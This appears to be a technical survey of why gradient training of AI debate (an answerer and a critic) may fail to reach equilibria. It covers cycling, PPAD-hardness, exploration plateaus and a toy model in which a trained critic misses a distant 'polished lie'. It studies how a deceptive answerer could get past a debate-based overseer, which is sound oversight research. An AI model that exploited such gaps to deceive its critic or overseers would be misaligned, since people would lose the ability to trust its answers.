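Degenerate stationary points are the normal case in large networks. In a typical language model, one can double certain weights and halve others that multiply them without changing any output. The payoff stays constant along such a change, so at a stationary point f_yy has zero curvature in that direction. No stationary point of such a critic passes the strict test, so the theorem does not determine which of them are local minimax points. Zhang and colleagues find that gradient methods often fail to converge to degenerate local minimax points.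 A penalty on large weights would remove some of the flat directions but would also change the game.

The third limit concerns training at a moderate ratio, where the attracting points include some that are bad for both sides.

### Attractors that are not local equilibria

*The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) showed that gradient descent-ascent from a random start almost never converges to a stationary point that repels it. It also showed that every strict local Nash point attracts training, but that other points can too. The quadratic game above has such a point at any τ > 1.

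That case is harmless, because the origin is still a local minimax point. The following game, with two weights for each debater, is worse:

f = −x₁² + 5x₁y₁ − 2y₁² + 2x₂² + 5x₂y₂ + y₂².

The game is the sum of two separate games. In the first, the Jacobian has trace 2 − 4τ and determinant 17τ, so the origin attracts training when τ > ½. In the second, the trace is 2τ − 4 and the determinant is also 17τ, so the origin attracts training when τ < 2. If the two debaters learn at equal speed (τ = 1), training settles at the origin in both games.

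At that point the answerer would gain by changing x₁ in either direction, and the critic by changing y₂ in either direction, so it is neither a local Nash point nor a local minimax point with either player leading. Training stays there because each player responds to the other's improvements in a way that cancels them. If the critic starts to raise y₂, the answerer shifts x₂ against it before the gain can build up. Jin and colleagues prove that such games exist for every fixed ratio.

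In a debate, y₂ might be the critic's habit of checking cited sources. A critic that doesn't check sources would win more often against the current answerer if it started to. But each time it starts, the answerer quickly learns to cite better sources, and the critic's reward for checking vanishes before the habit is established. A developer who saw both networks stop changing might conclude that the critic had nothing left to learn, even though it could still improve slightly with the answerer held fixed.

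Training can also settle into a pattern that contains no stationary point at all. Take

f = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

where ε is small and positive. The added term rewards the critic a little for specialising in either direction, up to a point. The only stationary point is the origin, and there the critic is at a local minimum of its own payoff. In the limit of small steps, the critic's weight obeys the van der Pol equation, which engineers have used since the 1920s to describe electrical circuits that oscillate by themselves. From every start except the origin, the pair ends up on one loop, roughly a circle of radius 1.15, and goes round it indefinitely.

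The loop attracts training from both sides, so training returns to it after a small disturbance. With f = xy, by contrast, the circle that training follows depends on where it starts. *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2021) proves that a wide class of training methods can end up in attracting loops like this one with probability arbitrarily close to 1, even when the game has only two weights and the slopes are noisy estimates.

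A loop can also keep training away from a stable equilibrium. With ε(−7.5y² + 6.25y⁴ − y⁶) as the added term, the origin becomes a local Nash point, and training converges to it if the initial weights are within a distance of about 1. Training that starts further out approaches a loop of radius about 2 and never reaches the origin, although the game has no other stationary point. The equilibrium is only local, because with x at 0 the critic gets 0 at y = 0 but about 7.5ε at y = 1.85.

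One remedy is to let the critic finish learning before each answerer step. Jin and colleagues analyse a procedure that replaces the critic each time with one whose payoff is within ε of the best possible against the current answerer. The answerer then minimises φ(x), the payoff a best-responding critic gets against it, so training no longer cycles. Over T steps, the average squared slope of a smoothed version of φ shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, down to a floor proportional to ε.

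This guarantee requires a critic that does nearly as well as any possible critic, including those that would catch the answerer with an attack unlike any in training. In the cosine game of the last section, for example, a critic trained by small steps stays on its current peak and never finds the better one, so it fails this requirement. The procedure therefore helps with cycling only to the extent that a developer can already find a nearly optimal critic.

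### Why stationary points are harder to find in games

Researchers have proposed many other training methods, and one of them might avoid all these failures. Complexity theory can show whether any method could reliably find even a stationary point, the weakest notion in the last section. Finding global equilibria is not a realistic target, since Jin and colleagues note that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

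In ordinary training, by comparison, one network minimises a loss. Each step downhill lowers the loss, which cannot fall forever, so the slope must eventually become small. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, recall that gradient descent reaches a slope of at most ε within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², whatever the number of weights. For ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 steps.

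In a game, no such quantity falls at every step. The answerer lowers f and the critic raises it, so on f = xy the payoff can return to the same value many times. A stationary point still exists under the conditions given earlier. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that the training step leaves some pair of weights unchanged but doesn't give a way to reach that pair.

The complexity class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994, captures this situation. Its model problem, End-of-the-Line, has a huge collection of nodes, each labelled with N binary digits. One small program gives the successor of any node, and another gives its predecessor. An arrow runs from node A to node B if the first program gives B for A and the second gives A for B. Each node therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the nodes form separate lines and loops. The node labelled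 with all zeros starts a line, which must end somewhere because there are finitely many nodes. The task is to find the end of any line, or the start of a line other than this one.

Following the line from the zero node always works, but with 100-digit binary labels the line can have about 10³⁰ nodes. No known method is fast on every instance, even though a solution always exists and is quick to check. PPAD is the class of problems that can be efficiently translated into End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line can be efficiently translated into it, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. The assumption that no such method exists is written PPAD ≠ P, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

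The best-known problem in PPAD is finding a Nash equilibrium in a finite two-player game, which is PPAD-complete (as hard as any problem in PPAD) if the game need not be zero-sum. Efficient algorithms exist for zero-sum games with a finite table of strategies. Debate between policies is of this easier kind, though far too large to solve in practice. The hardness described below arises when each player chooses a set of weights.

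### From joint limits to independent ones

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021) proved the first result of this kind in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*. They showed that the problem of finding approximate stationary points is in PPAD, and that it is PPAD-hard when the limits on the weights are joint, meaning that the values open to one player depend on the other's choice. A typical joint limit keeps each of the answerer's weights close to the matching weight of the critic.

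The proof depends mainly on the joint limits on x and y. Later, simpler versions use a payoff of the form f(x, y) = ⟨F(x), y − x⟩, where F assigns a direction of movement to each point and has resting points that are hard to find. The critic's uphill direction is F(x). The answerer's downhill direction is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − y. If the limits keep x and y nearly equal, that extra term is negligible and both players move along F, so a stationary pair gives a resting point of F.

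Without the joint limit, x and y can move apart and the extra term can dominate. In games that are not zero-sum, the standard way to keep them together is to reward one player for staying close to the other. In a zero-sum game, that reward is the other player's loss, so the other player gains by moving away. Two separate debaters have no joint limits, so the 2021 result did not apply to them.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni closed this gap in February 2026 with *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, which proves that the problem is PPAD-hard even if each weight may take any value between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. Their game uses the distance between x and y to carry information, instead of forcing them together.

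The game simulates a circuit of logic gates. Each gate has a block of the answerer's weights and a matching block of the critic's. The gate outputs 1 if the two blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close. The slopes of the payoff push the blocks apart or together, depending on the gate's inputs.

Each output also feeds into later gates, whose slopes interfere with it. To cancel this interference, the construction uses many copies of each block, each with an extra term for a different guess of the interference. The interference grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies, so with enough copies the range of guesses covers it, and at least some copies have a nearly correct guess.

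A gate might still fail, so the construction puts a second hard problem inside each gate, a version of the payoff ⟨F(x), y − x⟩ from above. At any stationary point, either all gates work and the weights encode a solution to the circuit problem, or some gate has failed and its two blocks lie close together, which gives a resting point of F. Finding either one is PPAD-hard, so a fast algorithm for finding stationary points would solve a PPAD-hard problem.

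That result assumes that PPAD ≠ P and that the algorithm can inspect the program that computes the payoff. A developer training debaters can only run debates at the current weights and get back estimates of the payoff and its slopes. Bernasconi and colleagues studied this setting in May 2026 and proved a result that needs no unproved assumption. With d weights per player, any algorithm must in the worst case evaluate the payoff or its slopes a number of times that grows exponentially with d (at least like 2 raised to some fixed power of d). This holds even if the required accuracy is only moderately fine, and however much computation the algorithm does between evaluations.

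Training two opposed networks is therefore provably harder than training one. Gradient training can bring a single network with a smooth loss to a point where the slope is small, in a number of steps that does not depend on the network's size. No method can guarantee this for two opposed networks without taking exponentially many steps.

### Quadratic payoffs and one weight each

The hardness does not depend on the elaborate payoffs in these constructions. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic payoffs with independent limits on the weights, even if no weight appears squared and each weight occurs in at most three terms. The concurrent *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reaches similar results by a related method.

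A stationary point of a quadratic game is easy to find when the weights have no limits, because the slopes are linear and the point is the solution of a system of linear equations. Limits make this harder, because each weight may end at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. A game with 100 weights has 3¹⁰⁰ such combinations, each with its own system of equations.

If no weight appears squared, the payoff is linear in each weight taken alone. A stationary point is then a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each weight is a separate player. The weights of one network share a payoff but cannot coordinate a change. It is therefore hard to find even a pair of networks in which neither can improve by changing a single weight.

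If the payoff is concave in the critic's weights for each fixed answerer, the critic has no separate peaks to jump between. Known methods can then find a local equilibrium with compute that grows only polynomially with 1/ε and the number of weights. The problem becomes hard when neither player's payoff is concave in its own weights, which is generally the case for neural networks.

Anagnostides and colleagues had already proved a hardness result in 2025 for a single network in both roles. A symmetric game always has a stationary point at which both players have the same weights, but they showed that finding one is PPAD-complete, even for quadratic payoffs. The coin-toss game of the last section is symmetric, and training a shared network on it can stop only at such a point. Every symmetric game can arise from training a shared network, so the hardness applies to shared networks in general.

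Using two networks does not avoid the problem if both start from the same weights and run the same algorithm. In a symmetric game their gradients are then identical at every step, so their weights never diverge and they can only reach symmetric equilibria, which are hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that no method of this type converges to stationary points in polynomial time in all games unless PPAD = P. This result covers the extra-gradient method and gradient descent-ascent with simultaneous updates and equal learning rates, but not training in which the players take turns to update. Looking for equilibria with different weights does not solve the problem in general, because it is NP-hard to decide whether a symmetric game has an equilibrium in which the players' weights clearly differ.

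The smallest possible case is a game with one weight for each player. In October 2026, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) proved in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding a local equilibrium is hard even in this case, though in a weaker sense. Brute force still works, because checking a fine grid of points takes a number of evaluations proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the accuracy required. They rule out a method that gains accuracy as quickly as repeated halving, which adds a digit to the root of an equation every few steps.

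Their payoff function is defined on a square. Almost everywhere, its slopes push both players towards the bottom-left corner, where a narrow channel begins. The channel runs up and to the right, with turns that the algorithm cannot predict, and ends at the only approximate stationary point. Each evaluation reveals only a small piece of the channel, so the number of evaluations any deterministic algorithm needs to reach accuracy ε grows at least like 1/√ε. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies this minimum by about 3.2.

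They prove that, for an algorithm that can inspect the payoff's program, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in CLS. CLS is a smaller class than PPAD and includes finding a stationary point of an ordinary loss to very high accuracy. Its problems can be pictured as End-of-the-Line with a counter that rises along every line, playing the same role as the falling loss in minimisation. The two-dimensional result is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness, and it concerns solutions accurate to many digits, which debate training does not need.

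### What the hardness rests on

Many lower bounds in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that satisfy a list of simple logical conditions, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), the new algorithms run in time 2 raised to a multiple of n · log log n / √(log n), where n is the number of variables. This exponent is smaller than n by a factor that grows very slowly.

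The PPAD-hardness results need only PPAD ≠ P, not that hypothesis. PPAD ≠ P is also unproved. Proving it would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, every problem in PPAD could be solved in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) described P versus NP as still open on 3 December 2026. The lower bounds on the number of evaluations, for many weights and for two, hold whether or not P equals NP.

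Anagnostides and colleagues also show that finding symmetric stationary points to an accuracy that stays fixed as the game grows takes about n^(log n) time for n weights. This is more than any polynomial and less than exponential. The bound does assume a relative of the refuted hypothesis, the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, which is the conjecture that End-of-the-Line takes nearly exponential time.

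*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the October algorithms do not directly contradict this conjecture. The conjecture already allows an exponent smaller than n by a power of log n, and the new algorithms save no more than that. They do speed up End-of-the-Line slightly, because a list of logical conditions can encode the search for the end of a line. The bound still stands, but the best known algorithms are now closer to refuting the conjecture it depends on. An algorithm with exponent n^0.99 would refute it.

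### What this means for one training run

A worst-case result shows that every efficient method fails on some games in a class, but not whether training fails on a particular debate game. The hard games contain circuits, hidden channels and finely tuned cancellations, and nobody has shown that the payoff of a debate between language models contains anything similar. The June 2026 result weakens this argument somewhat, because its payoffs are quadratic, the simplest kind of curved payoff. But their coefficients are still carefully chosen, while those of a debate game come from human text, a judge and a training set.

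The results also do not apply to checking whether a given pair of networks is nearly stationary. A developer can estimate both slopes by running debates, and if they are close to zero, the pair is nearly stationary, however hard it would have been to guarantee this in advance. For a large network the estimate is noisy and could miss a larger slope in some rarely visited direction, but it is still direct evidence about that run.

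A steady win rate is much weaker evidence. Suppose a debate game contained 10,000 independent copies of f = xy, one per topic, and each pair of weights was circling its own equilibrium from a random starting position. The gains and losses would largely cancel, and the average payoff per topic would swing only about 1% as much as the payoff on a single topic. The win rate would look settled while every part of both policies kept changing. This change could be detected from the slopes, because on f = xy the length of the combined slope equals the distance from the equilibrium and does not shrink as the pair circles.

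Because of this hardness, a developer cannot claim that two debaters are at a local equilibrium just because they trained for long enough with gradient descent-ascent or any other efficient general-purpose algorithm. The same kind of argument is valid for stationary points when a single network is trained on a smooth loss. For debate, the evidence has to come from the particular networks or from special structure in the game. Measured slopes near zero would not establish a local Nash point, because the two-part game above has a stationary point where both debaters have a small improvement available. The developer would also have to hold one network fixed, train the other from its current weights, and see whether it gains.

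## When a local equilibrium in the weights is a global one in the game

Worst-case hardness does not rule out games with helpful structure. Debate has some, because its average payoff is linear in how each debater mixes its policies. If training the weights worked like training the behaviour directly, then whenever no small change could improve either debater, no large change could either, including a switch to a lie far from its current policy. Several theorems prove, for particular classes of games, that a local equilibrium in the weights is a global one.

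### Games that are simple in their outputs

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, define a hidden convex-concave game as one with the payoff

f(x, y) = L(F(x), G(y)).

F turns the answerer's weights into outputs, such as the probabilities of its arguments, and G does the same for the critic. L is convex in the answerer's outputs and concave in the critic's. In the toy debate from the first section, which has this form, F and G are S-shaped and L(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). At an equilibrium of L, neither player can gain by changing its outputs, however large the change.

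They prove that gradient descent-ascent, in the limit of small steps, brings the outputs to an equilibrium of L under three conditions:

- L is strictly convex in the answerer's outputs or strictly concave in the critic's, so that it curves for at least one player;
- each output has its own weights, which affect no other output;
- the start is "safe", meaning that no output begins at a flat spot and each can reach its equilibrium value by moving steadily uphill or downhill.

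The proof is short when each player has one weight and one output. Write p = F(x) and q = G(y), and let (p\*, q\*) be the equilibrium. By the chain rule,

dp/dt = −F′(x)² · ∂L/∂p  and  dq/dt = G′(y)² · ∂L/∂q.

Each output moves in the direction it would take if the player could train it directly, and the weights affect only its speed. To cancel the speeds, the proof measures distance from the equilibrium by

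H = ∫ (z − p\*)/F′² dz + ∫ (z − q\*)/G′² dz,

where the integrals run from the equilibrium values to the current ones and the slopes are those at the weights that produce output z. Then

dH/dt = −(p − p\*) · ∂L/∂p + (q − q\*) · ∂L/∂q ≤ L(p\*, q) − L(p, q\*) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because L is convex in p and concave in q. The second holds because neither player gains by deviating unilaterally from the equilibrium. So H never rises, and with strict curvature it falls until the outputs reach an equilibrium.

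Without curvature, H can stay constant, and the pair circles. In the toy debate, H equals cosh x + cosh y up to a constant, which is the conserved quantity from the last section. In 2019, Flokas and colleagues showed that the time averages of the outputs still converge to the equilibrium in such two-strategy games. A developer could therefore save many versions of each network during training and pick one of each at random before every debate.

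A small penalty on the outputs stops the circling. Flokas and colleagues add λ/2 times the squared outputs to the answerer's loss and subtract the same term for the critic. They prove that a small λ moves the equilibrium only slightly when the original game has a unique, well-behaved equilibrium, and that a larger λ speeds up convergence. In the toy debate, with 2p − 1 and 2q − 1 as the outputs and λ = 0.1, each lap near the equilibrium reduces the distance to it by about 47%.

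The safe start is the most fragile condition. Suppose the critic's output q, the probability that it prepares for the first line of argument, rises to a small peak of 0.3 as its weight increases, then dips, then climbs to 1. A critic that starts before the dip ends at 0.3. The answerer then takes the first line more and more often, and the critic's payoff approaches (2 · 1 − 1)(2 · 0.3 − 1) = −0.4, although the value of the game is 0. No small change in its weight helps the critic, but a critic with a weight well past the dip would win nearly every debate against this answerer. The 2019 paper proves that such spurious equilibria can attract training from a whole region of starting points.

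### Networks whose weights affect many outputs

*Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) drops the condition that each output has its own weights. Each weight may affect all of its player's outputs, but the two players must still have separate weights. The paper also requires the possible outputs to fill a convex set, up to its boundary, and the Jacobian J, the matrix of how fast each output changes with each weight, to have full rank everywhere. Full rank means that for any small change in the outputs, some small change in the weights produces it.

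This condition rules out spurious equilibria. Let g be the gradient of L with respect to the outputs, and J the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights. The gradient with respect to the weights is then Jᵀg. If J has full row rank, Jᵀg = 0 only when g = 0, so a stationary point in the weights is also stationary in the outputs. If L is convex-concave in the outputs, that point is a global equilibrium.

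Training may still circle such a point or drift away from it. Sakos and colleagues therefore multiply each player's gradient by a correction matrix built from J, so that the outputs move almost as if the player trained them directly. With strong curvature and exact gradients, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. With noisy gradients, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. In one test game, 30 players with five weights each decide whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. The corrected method converged to the equilibrium, while ordinary gradient descent never reached it. The exact correction is infeasible for a language model, because a network with a billion weights would need a matrix with 10¹⁸ entries.

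D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, study training in which a network makes each ideal output step only approximately. When one network minimises a smooth loss, training converges if every step removes some fixed fraction of the remaining error. They show that in games, training can diverge even if each step halves the squared error. For example, when f = ½x² + xy − ½y², updates that follow only the xy term spiral outward. They also point out that the set of outputs a network can produce is not convex in general, though it is for linear models and for networks large enough to fit any data.

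Very wide networks can meet the rank condition without any correction. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that two networks with one hidden layer each converge to a global equilibrium with high probability when they take turns to update. They mention debates between language models among the games that motivate the work. Their proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which for the critic takes the form

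½ · |∂f/∂y|² ≥ μ · (payoff of a best response − current payoff).

A small slope therefore implies a small gap to the best response. The constant μ is the curvature of L times the square of the smallest singular value of J, which measures how strongly the weights control the output direction they control least. If that singular value falls to zero during training, the guarantee no longer holds. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis interpret a value near zero as a sign that the network is leaving some strategies unexplored. They prove that, from a suitable random start, training reaches the equilibrium before the weights move far enough for the value to fall to zero.

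The required width grows like n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input size. With 10,000 examples and inputs of 1,000 numbers, that is around a billion hidden units, ignoring constants. Comparable results for a single network minimising a loss need width that grows only like n. The theorem also requires strong curvature in the outputs, and it does not cover deep networks.

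Gidel and colleagues report more encouraging results at a small scale. In what they call a latent game, each player feeds random numbers into a network that turns them into a move, so the network represents a mixed strategy. They trained two small networks on a smoothed version of Colonel Blotto, in which players with equal armies divide them among three battlefields. With ordinary gradient descent-ascent, the amount a best response could win from the trained network, averaged over 40 runs, fell as the slopes shrank. But a move in this game has only two free numbers, so training can easily sample all the alternatives.

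### Gradient domination and exploration

A debate can be modelled as a Markov game whose state is the transcript so far, and the players' actions move the game from one state to the next. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, study two-player zero-sum Markov games in which each player's policy is a table of separate probabilities for every action in every state. They prove gradient domination, meaning that a player's gap to its best response is at most a constant times the gain estimated from the slope of its payoff, plus a small term for exploration. Against a fixed opponent, every local optimum is therefore global.

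The size of the constant depends on which states training visits. Let A(s, a) be the advantage of action a in state s, meaning how much better it does than the current policy's average there. The total gain from switching to a best response is

Σ d\*(s) · (average advantage of the best response's actions in s),

where the sum runs over all states and d\*(s) is how often the best response visits s. The slope adds up the same kind of advantages but weights them by d(s), how often the current policy visits s. The gap can therefore exceed the gain predicted by the slope by at most the largest ratio d\*(s)/d(s).

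Daskalakis and colleagues bound this ratio using the states in which games begin, and their constant is finite only if games sometimes begin in every state that a best response would visit. Ordinary debates always start from a bare question, so the constant is infinite for them. If we use the states that the debaters actually visit instead of the starting states, the constant is finite but can be very large. For example, if a winning line of attack begins with a statement that the critic makes once in a million debates, the ratio is a million, and a predicted gain of 10⁻⁶ is compatible with a real gain of 1.

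Their convergence theorem also requires both players to explore by sometimes choosing an action uniformly at random. For a tolerance of 0.1, and ignoring constants, the answerer does this 10% of the time and the critic 1% of the time, and the critic learns about 32,000 times faster than the answerer. The theorem then guarantees that the answerers produced during training are, on average, within 0.1 of the best worst-case payoff. To get the same guarantee for the critic, a developer has to run the procedure again with the roles swapped.

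Random choice is a poor way to explore language. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each from a list of perhaps 50,000. If it chose uniformly at random, it would produce a particular 20-token argument with probability around 10⁻⁹⁴. According to *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), it is unclear which exploration techniques from other areas of reinforcement learning, if any, scale to modern language models.

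### Arguments that training almost never samples

Language-model training normally has no separate source of exploration. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) sets out the standard objective, in which the model learns from answers it samples itself. An argument it never samples therefore has no effect on the weights.

Suppose a critic chooses among several arguments and has one adjustable score θ for each. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by making each probability proportional to e^θ. The slope of the average payoff in an argument's score is then

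probability of the argument × advantage of the argument.

An argument with probability 10⁻⁶ and advantage 0.5 gets a push of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and appears about once in a million debates. Even then, with one rival argument and a step size of 0.1, a single winning sample raises its probability only from 1 in a million to about 1.1 in a million.

The table follows such a critic, with two arguments, a payoff difference of 0.5 and the same step size, until it uses the better argument half the time. The calculation uses exact slopes, so there is no sampling noise.

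| Starting probability | Push on the better argument | Steps to reach one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 130 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1,100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million |

This critic is on a plateau, where the payoff slopes only slightly towards something better. Some small changes still help it, unlike at a local optimum such as the peak at 0.3 in the earlier example, and following the slope for long enough would lead to the better argument. A softmax critic with separate scores and a fixed opponent has no bad local optimum. Every argument has a positive probability, so the pushes can all be zero only if all the advantages are zero, in which case no argument beats any other.

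A plateau and a true local optimum look the same in the training curves but need different remedies. More samples, or an outside source that supplies the missing argument, can get a critic off a plateau. At a true local optimum, more samples from nearby policies won't find anything better, and the critic needs a large change in its weights. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as open problems whether learning theory can detect that models are at a local minimum and whether some critical learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to an honest equilibrium.

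Plateaus can greatly slow learning even when the learner follows the exact gradient. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct problems where this happens to a single learner, even from a favourable starting policy. The number of steps to converge is the number of states raised to a power, and that power grows exponentially with how far ahead the learner must look.

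Debate makes the pushes even smaller, because the critic learns to refute a lie only in debates where the lie appears. If the answerer tells a particular lie once in a million debates and the critic finds the refutation 1% of the time, a refutation with an advantage of 1 gets an average push of 10⁻⁸. Training also does little to make the answerer tell the lie more often until it has sampled the lie and won.

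Training can also make rare arguments rarer. *R³L* (2026) describes a phase in which a language model assigns high probability to wrong answers and low probability to the correct one. The gradient then mostly lowers the probability of common wrong answers, and the freed probability need not go to the correct one. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that basic policy-gradient training causes diversity collapse, in which the model gives a narrower range of answers.

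The main reason for optimism is that language models have already learned from a great deal of human text. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* suggests that this prior knowledge may be the key to efficient exploration. A model that has read many cross-examinations may already produce most standard objections often enough to learn from them. The plateaus would then be confined to attacks and lies unlike anything the model usually writes, which are also what a safety argument most needs to cover.

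### How far language-model debaters meet the conditions

Debate does have the hidden structure, if the outputs are chosen correctly. The probability of a complete transcript t is A(t) · C(t), where A(t) multiplies the probabilities of all the answerer's tokens and C(t) multiplies those of the critic's. If r(t) is the critic's payoff, then

f = Σ A(t) · C(t) · r(t),

summed over all transcripts. This is linear in A and linear in C, and the possible values of each form a convex set. It has no curvature, so training would circle unless a developer added some.

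The rank condition fails because a language model has far fewer weights than possible transcripts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ transcripts of 100 tokens, while a network has perhaps a trillion weights. The rank of J cannot exceed the number of weights, so small weight changes cannot produce most of the possible small changes in behaviour. Some of the changes they miss might improve the debater, so a stationary point in the weights need not be an equilibrium of the game. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that whenever a better policy exists, some small weight change gains part of the improvement. Large networks may often satisfy this, but none of the theorems proves it for language models.

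All these theorems assume that the two players have separate weights, so shared weights break that assumption. Sharing is harmless if the network can adjust its outputs in the two roles independently, because the combined update to the weights is then zero only when the gradients with respect to both roles' outputs are zero. Giving a language model a separate prompt for each role does not guarantee this independence.

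Developers also commonly keep a model close to its starting version. One way is to subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. This penalty is strictly convex in the probabilities, so it supplies the curvature that the toy debate lacks and can stop the circling. But it also changes the best response. Against a fixed opponent, the best policy under the penalty gives each argument a probability proportional to

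(starting probability) × e^(payoff/β).

If an argument starts with probability 10⁻⁶ and earns 0.5 more than the alternatives, β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 148. Even after perfect optimisation, the critic then uses it in only roughly 1.5 debates out of 10,000. The critic usually chooses the argument only if β is below about 0.036. Training could therefore reach a global equilibrium of the penalised game in which the critic misses almost all of the 0.5 gain available in the original game. Lowering β removes this loss at the equilibrium but weakens the protection against circling. The critic also still has to sample the argument before it can learn to use it.

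## How a locally unexploitable debater can lose to a distant lie

No theorem guarantees that a local equilibrium between language-model debaters is a global one. A critic may therefore do well against every answerer similar to those it trained with, yet lose to a very different answerer that lies well. How much it can lose depends on how different that answerer can be.

### Local and global exploitability

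In this section, x stands for the critic's weights, y for the answerer's weights, and f(x, y) for the answerer's payoff. The player with weights x still minimises f and commits first. The debaters' letters are swapped because the critic now has to withstand opponents it has not faced.

Let (x\*, y\*) be a trained pair. The critic's local exploitability at radius r is the most that the answerer could gain by moving up to a distance r from its current weights:

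E(r) = max f(x\*, y) − f(x\*, y\*),  over all y within r of y\*.

At a local Nash point, E(r) is zero for every small enough r. A larger r admits more answerers, so E(r) can only stay the same or rise as r grows. Once r covers all permitted weights, E(r) is the full gain from a best response. Global exploitability is instead measured from the value V of the game. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that it is zero only if the critic's strategy belongs to a Nash equilibrium.

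Researchers settle for local equilibria because finding global ones "is unrealistic in games involving neural nets" (*Differentiable Game Mechanics*, 2019). But a local Nash equilibrium doesn't limit how much an opponent can win with a distant strategy. In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018), Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues warn that a local equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from a true one, and that more computation may not help because the problem comes from taking only small steps.

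### A critic that never meets the polished lie

Give each debater a single weight. The critic's x lies between −1 and 1, the answerer's y lies between −1 and 2, and the answerer's payoff, in arbitrary units, is

f(x, y) = 1.125y³ − 2.125y² + x² − 0.5xy².

At y = 0 the answerer gives the honest answer, near y = 1 it tells a clumsy lie, and at y = 2 it tells a polished one. The variable x is the critic's suspicion of fluent answers. Suspicion lowers the critic's reward by x², because the critic wastes turns attacking true statements, and raises it by 0.5xy² against a lie.

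Suppose training has brought the pair to (0, 0). The slopes ∂f/∂x = 2x − 0.5y² and ∂f/∂y = 3.375y² − 4.25y − xy are both zero there. The second derivatives are f_xx = 2 and f_yy = −4.25, so the critic is at a strict local minimum of f and the answerer is at a strict local maximum, which makes the honest pair a strict local Nash point.

Against this critic, an answerer with weight y earns y²(1.125y − 2.125). This is negative for y between 0 and 2.125/1.125, or about 1.89, so the critic's local exploitability is zero at every radius up to 1.89. It is 0.05 at radius 1.9, 0.26 at 1.95 and 0.5 at 2, the smallest radius that includes the polished lie. A developer could test every answerer up to 94% of the way to the polished lie without finding one that gains anything.

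Gradient ascent does not reach the distant lie, because the answerer's payoff falls as y rises from 0, to a minimum of −1.12 at y = 1.26. An answerer that starts below 1.26 returns to honesty. Making the critic learn faster does not change this, because (0, 0) attracts training at every timescale ratio.

The table gives the answerer's payoff against three critics:

| Critic | Honest answer (y = 0) | Clumsy lie (y = 1) | Polished lie (y = 2) | Most the critic concedes |
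|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, after training | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x = 0.25, best worst case | 0.0625 | −1.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| x = 1, best reply to the polished lie | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

For any x, the answerer's best choice is either the honest answer, y = 0, which earns x², or the polished lie, y = 2, which earns x² − 2x + 0.5. These payoffs are equal at x = 0.25. A less suspicious critic concedes more to the lie, and a more suspicious one concedes more to the honest answer, so the critic's best commitment is x = 0.25, which concedes 0.0625.

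The answerer can guarantee itself the same amount by telling the polished lie in a quarter of debates and being honest in the rest. Its average payoff is (x − 0.25)² + 0.0625, which is at least 0.0625 whatever the critic does. So the value of the game is 0.0625, and the trained critic's global exploitability is 0.5 − 0.0625 = 0.4375.

Training drives the critic away from its best commitment. At x = 0.25 and y = 0 the critic's slope is 0.5, so it gains by becoming less suspicious, and it keeps doing so until x = 0. Training against only honest answers also undoes a critic's ability to refute the polished lie. If the critic starts at x = 1 and the step size is 0.1, x shrinks by a fifth at each step and is below 0.25 after seven steps. The polished lie then has a higher payoff than the honest answer again.

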